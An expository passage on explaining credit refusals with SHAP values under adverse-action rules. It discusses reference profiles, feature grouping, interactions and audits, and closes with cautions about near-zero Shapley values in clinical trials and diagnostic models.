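Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, as the trade association America's Credit Unions points out in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* The reasons must also come from the stage at which the applicant failed. If the model passes an applicant and a loan officer then refuses them, the model's SHAP values do not explain the refusal.

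Lenders' duty to give accurate reasons has survived recent changes to the guidance on algorithms. In 2022 the CFPB stated that lenders must give accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. In 2023 it added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons are inaccurate or unspecific. It withdrew both statements in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), did not dispute any of their conclusions. In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B itself. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), the amendments concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the notice requirements stayed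 in place.

The official interpretation allows various methods of choosing reasons and describes two. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average, taken over either all applicants or those who only just passed. For an additive scorecard, this calculation is the same as marginal SHAP with the chosen group of applicants as the background data. But if the model has interactions, a factor has no score of its own to compare, and the lender needs another way to divide the total among the factors.

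### The bank procedure

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed one. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, divide the difference in log-odds of default between the refused applicant and an approved reference profile:

1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Combine closely related features into factors, such as several measures of late payment.
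3. Compute each factor's SHAP value, with the reference profile as the baseline.
4. Name the factors with the largest values as the reasons.

The bank later filed a patent application for the procedure, which doesn't show that it uses it.

Baseline removal suits the legal requirement, because a lender that relied on conditional SHAP might name a factor that the model never scored.

Nair and colleagues demonstrate feature grouping on a neural network trained on 40,000 simulated customers. For one applicant, with a predicted default probability of 86%, three of the four largest SHAP values belonged to measures of late payment, so a four-reason notice would have given nearly the same reason three times. Grouping these measures left room for other reasons. It also raised the value for the age of the applicant's credit history from 1.57 to 1.79, although that feature was in a group by itself,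 because SHAP had been dividing its interactions among more features. For example, if credit age interacts with two late-payment measures, it gets a third of the interaction's effect before those measures are grouped together and half afterwards.

### Which approved applicant to compare with

In the same demonstration, the lender refuses anyone whose predicted default probability is above 25%. The reference profile's probability is only 1.6%, and another refused applicant's is 29.4%. In log-odds, this applicant missed approval by 0.22, but the SHAP values add up to 3.24, the applicant's distance from the reference profile. Credit age accounts for 59% of that distance and credit inquiries (requests by lenders to see the applicant's record) for 36%. These shares describe how the applicant differs from a very safe customer, and most of that difference has nothing to do with narrowly missing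 the cut-off.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting justifies a reference close to the cut-off. A notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and it is meant to help the applicant see where they fell short. One of the two official methods also uses applicants who only just passed. The bank procedure allows such a reference, though its demonstration uses a different one.

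Even among approved applicants near the cut-off, the choice of comparison group can change the main reason given for a refusal. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto (who also worked on the bank procedure) and Burakov simulated a lender that refuses the riskiest 20% of applicants. They compared each refused applicant with 50 approved ones just below the risk cut-off, chosen either at random or by similarity to the refused applicant. They measured similarity by how often the model's decision trees put two applicants in the same leaf. The main reason differed between the two methods for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the data, while keeping the same comparison applicants, changed the main reason for only about 7%.

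One of their applicants had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards.

| Comparison group | Average share of credit used | Share of group with an overdue account | SHAP value of late payments | SHAP value of revolving credit | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53% | 54% | +1.87 | −0.07 | 1.76 |
| Similar | 27% | 100% | +0.61 | +1.14 | 1.75 |

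The applicant and the model are the same in both rows. Everyone in the similar group also had an overdue account, so late payments account for less of the gap and revolving credit accounts for more. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large, but it shows how a lender could get either reason from correct SHAP values. The random group seems closer to the official method, which averages over applicants who only just passed. Whichever group a lender uses, it should choose before seeing the results, so that it can't pick the more convenient reason.

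The grouped SHAP value doesn't determine how to word the explanation either. "Revolving credit" combines the balance, the limit and the share used, so a high value for the group could reflect a high balance or a low limit.

### Refused for a combination

Suppose a lender's model starts from log-odds of default of −4. It adds 2 if the applicant has both high debt and a short credit history, and nothing if they have only one of these. The lender refuses anyone above −2.5.

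An applicant with high debt and a short history scores −2, and the lender refuses them. A reference profile with neither problem scores −4, so the gap is 2 and each factor has a SHAP value of 1. The notice would list "amount of debt" and "length of credit history". Both reasons are accurate, and changing either factor alone would lower the score to −4 and reverse the decision. But the applicant can't tell this from the notice, because the SHAP values and the notice would be identical if the model instead added 2 when *either* problem was present. In that case, the applicant would have to fix both.

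The order of the reasons can also mislead. Suppose the model adds 1.2 for many recent credit inquiries, regardless of the rest of the record, and a second applicant has all three problems. The SHAP values are 1.2 for inquiries and 1 each for debt and credit history, so inquiries are listed first.

| Application | Log-odds of default | Probability of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | −0.8 | 31% | Refused |
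| With few inquiries | −2.0 | 12% | Refused |
| With low debt | −2.8 | 6% | Approved |
| With a long credit history | −2.8 | 6% | Approved |

Changing the top reason, inquiries, would not reverse the decision by itself, but changing either of the other two would. A lender that gave only the top reason would therefore direct the applicant to the wrong problem. If the lender had explained probabilities instead of log-odds, the decision would have been the same, but debt and credit history would have come first, with SHAP values of 0.10 each against 0.09 for inquiries.

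Shanklin and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the setting does not determine how interactions should be treated. Dividing a joint effect among several factors avoids counting it in full for each one, which is a reasonable way to attribute a gap. However, it can leave a factor off the list even when correcting that factor would remove the whole effect. If the debt figure in the second applicant's record were wrong, a notice that mentioned only inquiries would give them no reason to check it.

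Splitting joint effects between features could also make a notice less effective at preventing discrimination. Congress required lenders to give reasons partly because lenders who have to explain their decisions should be less likely to discriminate. If a protected characteristic counted against applicants only in combination with another feature, SHAP would assign it only part of the joint effect, and it could rank too low to appear in the notice.

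Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone would not solve the problem. When either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would score both faults zero. Shanklin and colleagues raise this objection themselves but don't propose a replacement rule.

A lender could instead look for the smallest sets of changes that would reverse the refusal. In the example, either lower debt or a longer credit history would be enough, but in the version where either problem alone causes a refusal, the applicant would need both changes. If the lender has computed the SHAP values exactly, this takes no extra model runs, because it already has the model's output for every combination of factors. It loses that information only when it averages the outputs into one number per factor.

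The lender could then write "high debt combined with a short credit history", which would tell the applicant that the two factors mattered together. The CFPB's sample notice is a checklist of single reasons, such as too few credit references, and the official interpretation doesn't require more detail, but it doesn't appear to prohibit it either. It would still help to add that lower debt alone would have been enough, since applicants can lengthen their credit history only by waiting.

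These studies do not show how often real notices mislead applicants in these ways. Nair and colleagues used simulated customers. Sudjianto and Burakov also analysed 9,443 real records of home-equity borrowers, but they set the cut-off themselves and had no real notices to compare with their results. An audit would need the model that made the decisions, the applications as the model scored them, and the reasons the lender sent. The auditor could then change the named factors, alone and together, and count how many refusals become approvals. They would also have to test the factors the lender left out, because a notice can list only accurate reasons and still omit the most important one.

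### Eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero

Each eligibility criterion in a clinical trial shrinks the pool of patients who can take part. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study by Liu and colleagues that used Shapley values to find out which criteria affect a trial's hazard ratio for survival. This ratio compares the death rate of treated patients with that of a control group, so a ratio below 1 favours the treatment. Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value near zero to mean that applying the criterion made no difference to the hazard ratio.

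Bilodeau and colleagues cite this as an example of an inference that fails in general. Their theorem doesn't quite fit this case, though, because it concerns features that can take many values, whereas a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. With only two settings and no interactions, a Shapley value of exactly zero means the criterion has no effect. The inference therefore depends on whether the criteria interact.

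Here is an invented trial with two criteria that do:

| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.90 |
| B only | 0.80 |
| A and B | 0.70 |

Adding criterion A raises the hazard ratio by 0.10 if A is added first and lowers it by 0.10 if A is added after B, so A's Shapley value is 0. B's Shapley value is −0.10. A researcher who dropped A because its Shapley value is 0 would raise the hazard ratio from 0.70 to 0.80 and lose a third of the apparent benefit.

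Shapley values close to zero can also mislead. Suppose five criteria all exclude the same group of patients, and excluding that group lowers the hazard ratio by 0.10. Each criterion has a Shapley value of −0.02, which looks negligible. Dropping any one of them changes nothing, because the other four still exclude those patients, but dropping all five raises the hazard ratio by 0.10.

Liu and colleagues' conclusion may still be right for the trials they studied. One can check it by recalculating the hazard ratio without the criteria in question, first one at a time and then all together. The joint test matters most because a trial designer acting on the finding would drop the criteria together. Each new hazard ratio also needs a confidence interval, since changing the criteria changes which patients are compared and how many.

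Diagnostic models need the same kind of check. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of asking whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease. A SHAP value near zero for the watermark on one image can't rule this out. A hospital could add the mark to some images, remove it from others and compare the predictions. It should do this for patients with and without the disease and for images from different machines, because the watermark may affect the prediction only in combination with something else in the image.

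Clinicians may not notice such problems on their own. In the fraud study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, Shapley explanations raised reviewers' confidence but not their accuracy. The same could happen in a hospital.
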